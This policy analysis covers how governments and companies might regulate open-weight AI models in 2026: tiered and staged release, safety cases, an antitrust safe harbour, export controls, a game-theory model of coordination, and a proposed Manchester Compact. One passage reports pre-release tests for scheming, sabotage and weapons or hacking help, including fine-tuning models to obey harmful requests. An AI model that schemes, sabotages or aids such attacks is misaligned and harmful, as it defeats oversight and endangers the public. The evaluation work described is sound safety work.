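The EU's AI Act applies the same rules to models from every country. If K3 qualifies as a systemic-risk model, Moonshot has the same duties in Europe as OpenAI. Moonshot probably could not claim the open-source exemption even for a smaller model under the same licence, because K3's terms require large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. For the same reason, K3 would be Weights Available AI under the G7's labels. Moonshot also sells online access to K3, and revenue from those sales has reportedly tripled since the release, so the Commission may have more influence over Moonshot than over a developer that only gives weights away.

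National regulators have mostly acted against Chinese apps, which send personal data to China. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads the following month until DeepSeek changed its practices. Japan's privacy regulator warned users that DeepSeek stored their data in China. Companies could still run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines.

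South Korea went further in its national model competition by requiring teams to start with new weights, which excluded fine-tuned versions of both Chinese and American models. Britain has tested Chinese models alongside the United States but has not tried to restrict their publication.

Southeast Asian governments have tended to hedge. Sharma notes that developers of the region's leading models use a mix of American and Chinese bases so that neither country can cut off the supply alone. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day under pressure from Washington.

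## Late 2026: proposals for open release under safety conditions

By late 2026 researchers, companies and lawyers had proposed several ways for developers to publish strong models without giving up safety. A developer could open a model only as far as tests showed was safe, or widen access in stages. Governments could reward companies that publish tested models, control something other than the weights, or prepare for misuse. None of these had become a common rule among the partners by early December. Every proposal except preparing for misuse also faced the problem that a developer in one country might publish what another country's government had held back. Britain hoped to tackle this problem in 2027 through an international agreement called the Manchester Compact.

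### Openness in proportion to tested risk

The Centre for Future Generations wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and reissued it in February 2026. The paper proposed that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was still valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could use it in a sandbox without access to the weights. The Centre accepted that some models might be too dangerous to release in any of these ways, which would leave most of the world without them.

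Developers would still decide whether to release a model, but national safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods. The main evidence would be a "safety case", a format that Britain's AI Security Institute has worked on. The developer makes a precise claim, for example that the model can't guide a novice through making a certain toxin even after fine-tuning, then presents its evidence and explains why it supports the claim. Weapons specialists and intelligence agencies would help the institutes decide which threats to test for. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter version of the argument, adds that these agencies would get early warning of new AI abilities in return.

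The tier for vetted researchers is the weakest part, because each researcher would hold a copy that could leak. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights appeared on public file-sharing sites within about two weeks. For a really dangerous model, the sandbox is the better choice, although it rules out some research.

Other proposals would make safety testing mandatory. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) called for tests of every model, regardless of origin. Third Way, a Washington think tank, would require an independent evaluation before any laboratory releases a frontier model in the United States. It would define "frontier" by both training volume and capability, which would cover an efficiently trained model that the EU's compute threshold might miss.

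### Opening a model in stages

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American company Thinking Machines Lab describes how it wants to release its models. A small group would first use a model through a monitored online service, and the public would follow. Users could then fine-tune the model on the company's computers, and the company might eventually publish the weights. Until it publishes them, the company could watch for misuse and cut people off. Defenders would get access early enough to repair weaknesses and build their own filters.

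Thinking Machines decides when to move to the next stage and may decide to stop. Before publishing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, it ran its own tests and gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tested whether the models would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. These did no better on weapons and hacking tasks than existing open models.

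The company also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangers easier to exploit, since it is easy to customise and handles images and sound as well as text. This is a more careful way to assess marginal risk than comparing test scores, because a model can increase risk by being convenient to use.

Inkling was an easy case because, as the company acknowledges, it is not among the most capable models. Staging matters most for a model stronger than anything already public, and the company has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving such a model to the next stage. But it has a commercial reason to wait, because the stage just before publication is hosted fine-tuning, which it sells through its Tinker service.

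### A legal bargain for tested models

American AI companies say they want to cooperate against security threats, but competitors who coordinate risk breaking antitrust law. An article in the online journal Just Security explained that company lawyers won't let researchers approach their counterparts at other companies directly because the law is too unclear.

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed giving laboratories legal protection from antitrust claims (a "safe harbour") when they cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

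The schedule is meant to address the irregular timing of American open releases, whereas a startup that builds on Qwen or DeepSeek can expect another version. The trade would also give companies a reason to accept both openness and testing, which few of these proposals do.

But a schedule also puts pressure on evaluators to pass a model, because failing it would break a promise to everyone waiting for it. The law should therefore let a company postpone a model that fails, or publish an older one instead, without losing its protection. Companies that don't value the protection could refuse the trade. American law can't exempt anyone from European competition rules, so a group that included Mistral would probably need a matching arrangement in the EU.

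### Controls away from the weights

Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but "only at the right chokepoints", and that controlling the published weights would be a poor choice. Another article in Just Security warned that such controls would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would defeat the purpose of open access and do little about domestic misuse. It recommended judging models individually.

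Advanced chips are the clearest chokepoint in the AI supply chain. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, doubted that export controls can still determine which country leads in AI, but thought they remain effective at such chokepoints. A limit on chips takes effect before training starts, so it can slow even a developer that ignores every safety commitment. But it slows careful developers in the same country just as much, and it doesn't affect models that already exist.

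Governments could also focus on the companies through which most people use models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favored this over ineffective export controls. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who is using an open model to attack a hospital, which the model's developer can't do.

Controlling what models write is less promising. Frontier models can probably produce technical information that American law forbids people to send abroad, but Just Security pointed out that officials designed those rules for single transfers between known parties. The rules are poorly suited to a model that answers unlimited questions from anonymous users, and when someone runs an open model on a private machine, nobody else sees the answers.

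### Preparing for misuse

Better defences help whether or not anyone restricts a release. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argued that the hard limits on chemical and biological weapons are practical skill, laboratories, materials, equipment, controls on purchases, and the screening of DNA orders. Governments can tighten all of these without restricting models except practical skill, which is the one a better model is most likely to supply.

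The Centre for Future Generations wanted security agencies to set up teams that monitor AI-related incidents and to rehearse attacks jointly with other countries. It also recommended better protection for sensitive biological databases and more oversight of laboratory equipment. These measures would also work against the misuse of a stolen closed model.

International cooperation still helps defences, especially DNA screening, which a buyer may avoid by ordering abroad. But a country gets most of the benefit of repairing its own hospitals' software even if it acts alone, which isn't true of holding back a model.

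| Proposal | Who decides on release | Threshold | Evidence | If another country stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Developers, under standards from safety institutes | Left to the institutes | Safety case and specialists' threat assessments | Its developers can publish what others restrict |
| Compulsory testing (Third Way) | An official review before release | Training volume and capability | Independent evaluation | Its developers are covered only if they release in the United States |
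| Staged release | The developer | For Inkling, no material risk beyond existing open models | Internal, external and worst-case tests | Its releases make later ones easier to justify |
| Antitrust safe harbour | The developer, after independent evaluators pass the model | Passing the risk evaluation | Independent evaluation | Its developers publish as before |
| Controls at other points | The developer; officials control chips or services | Depends on the item controlled | Depends on the item controlled | Limits on chips work only if the few main suppliers join |
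| Better defences | The developer | None | Incident reports and exercises | Defences still work, with gaps |

### Free speech, enforcement and competition

Requiring permission to publish model weights may conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considered it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wanted any licensing system to include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor decided quickly, bore the burden of proof and got a prompt ruling from a court. A review of model weights could follow the same rules.

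The safe harbour raises fewer free-speech problems because companies choose to join. Better defences raise almost none.

Short deadlines make enforcement harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time, and a late result would be of little use for an open model that had already been released.

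The best answer is probably to pay for enough testers. The institute counted only about five frontier laboratories, and the assessment of Kimi K3 showed that testers can work quickly. Officials could ask a judge for more time to test the rare model that looks dangerous.

Another objection is that tests go out of date. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, a defence of the American exemption for open models, argued that users create thousands of variants after a release, so a federal test could be obsolete within days and still give the model a "misleading government-approved glow". Worst-case tests, such as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, partly answer this objection if the testers leave a safety margin for later techniques. Governments should also publish the results as measurements, without calling the model approved.

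The same article argued that mandatory tests would favour large companies, which can absorb months of legal costs. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics like David Sacks similarly fear "regulatory capture", in which safety rules protect the biggest companies from competitors. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warned that restrictions aimed at frontier laboratories would hurt startups that build on open models.

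How much required safety testing would burden small developers depends mostly on which models it covers. If it applied only to new models stronger than anything already public, a startup that adapted Qwen to summarise medical notes would not need to test its model. The few companies able to train a stronger model can usually afford a few weeks of testing, and the government could pay for it. But this doesn't answer the complaint that Chinese developers gain whenever American releases slow down.

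### Why one government's limits depend on the others

A government that limits a release bears most of the disadvantages. Schiffer expected users to move to Chinese models if American companies stopped publishing weights. Another Washington Examiner article predicted that countries seeking sovereign AI would do the same. Everyone shares the safety benefit, but it disappears if somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model.

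This had arguably already happened by 2025. Anthropic kept its Opus 4 model closed and added protections because the model might help people make weapons. The Centre for Future Generations noted that an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 then outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common test to check this.

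An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentives. Three governments each have a company about to publish a dangerous model. A government that blocks release loses 2 points in sales and influence. Each government gains 5 points in safety if all three block release, but none gains any if even one permits it, because that model is then available everywhere.

| A government's choice | Both others hold back | At least one other permits release |
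|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Permit release | 0 | 0 |

A government that expects the others to hold back should do the same, and one that expects a release should permit its own. Governments that all want the safer outcome can therefore still end up with the worse one because they don't trust each other. Holding back is worthwhile if:

5 × probability that both others hold back > 2

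The probability has to be above 40%. If the other two decide independently, a government needs to be at least 63% sure of each, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4. In a group of ten, it would have to be about 90% sure of each of the other nine.

Now suppose a fourth state, outside the group, will publish an equally dangerous model whatever the others do. The group can then only delay the danger. Suppose that the 5 points build up evenly over 12 months while software companies repair the flaws the model could exploit. If the outsider publishes after six months, each government gains 2.5 points and is still 0.5 ahead after paying the cost. If the outsider publishes after three months, each gains 1.25 and ends up 0.75 behind. The delay at which they break even is:

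12 months × 2 ÷ 5 = 4.8 months

The outsider also makes trust more important. With a six-month delay, each government needs to be 80% confident that both others will hold back, which means being about 89% confident in each.

These results assume that the whole cost falls at once, for instance because customers switch to another supplier and never return. If the cost also builds up month by month, and the governments lift their limits when the outsider publishes, even a short delay is worthwhile. This favours brief limits that are easy to lift. An outsider reduces what restraint achieves but doesn't always make it pointless, which weakens the argument that the United States can't regulate AI because China won't. An article in Lawfare called that argument a fallacy.

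The example unrealistically treats the three governments as equals. If a Korean company's model is weaker than one already online, South Korea loses something by holding it back and makes nobody safer. Most of the strongest models in late 2026 were American or Chinese, so those two governments' decisions mattered most. An agreement among the other democracies would help mainly by preparing their defences and putting pressure on the American and Chinese governments.

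Governments could lower the risk of acting first by passing laws that take effect only when named partners have passed similar ones. Many treaties work this way. The partners would still need shared tests to agree on which models are dangerous.

### The network of testing institutes

A network of government institutes has started to develop shared tests. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as its first members. China and India were not among them. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the British and American institutes had done.

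The network tested open-weight models from the start. Its first joint exercise, in late 2024, used the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of its academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and its tendency to invent facts that weren't in a text it had been given. A second exercise tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The third, in 2025, covered AI agents, using both open and closed models. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on hacking.

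Open weights suit this work because every institute can run an identical copy, whereas a company may change a closed service between tests. The exercises also showed how much the method affects results. For instance, a harmless difference in how two institutes set up an agent can change its score.

These exercises improved testing methods more than they informed any decision about release. The first two used models that people could already download, and the third focused on how to test agents, not on whether a particular model was safe to release. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came closest to a joint check before release, but it did not involve the rest of the network.

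The institutes also have different priorities. The Centre for Future Generations observed in 2025 that Britain concentrated on frontier risks while Singapore seemed more interested in how particular applications behave, but it saw the network as a promising way to reach common standards. A useful next step would be for members to agree on one test of dangerous biological or hacking ability and run it on an open model before its release. Governments could still respond differently to the result, but they would have the same evidence.

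### The Manchester Compact

Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a much larger group of countries to agree on safeguards. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, September 2026) reported that he planned to present Britain as an honest broker when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes most of the world's largest economies, among them the United States, China, India and the EU.

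On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham also cited evidence that AI had assisted a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably prove they will work on more powerful systems.

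None of the four subjects is specific to open weights, and they would apply to open models unevenly. Independent checks would work well if they took place before publication. Developers could disclose the risks they found in testing, but they would learn of incidents involving downloaded copies only if somebody told them. Human oversight is the hardest to apply. The person running a downloaded model can switch it off, but the developer can't, and neither can a government that doesn't know where the copy is. The negotiators would have to decide whether control by any human is enough.

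The G20 is a better fit for the problem than the G7 because it includes both China and the United States, the countries whose restraint matters most. But both also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which committed them to almost nothing, and American officials there rejected centralised oversight of AI. A narrow promise, such as testing the strongest open models for their ability to help with biological weapons before release, might have a better chance than a general one. It would require little of either government, and neither wants terrorists to have a model that can help them make such weapons.

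Britain has put this agreement ahead of a law of its own, although a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes some sense for limits on publication, since Britain would achieve little alone, but less for incident reporting or a legal right for the AI Security Institute to test models early, both of which would be useful even if no other country joined.

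Time is also short. If G20 leaders sign the compact in autumn 2027, and open models still trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, people will already be able to download models as capable at hacking as the best closed ones of early 2027.
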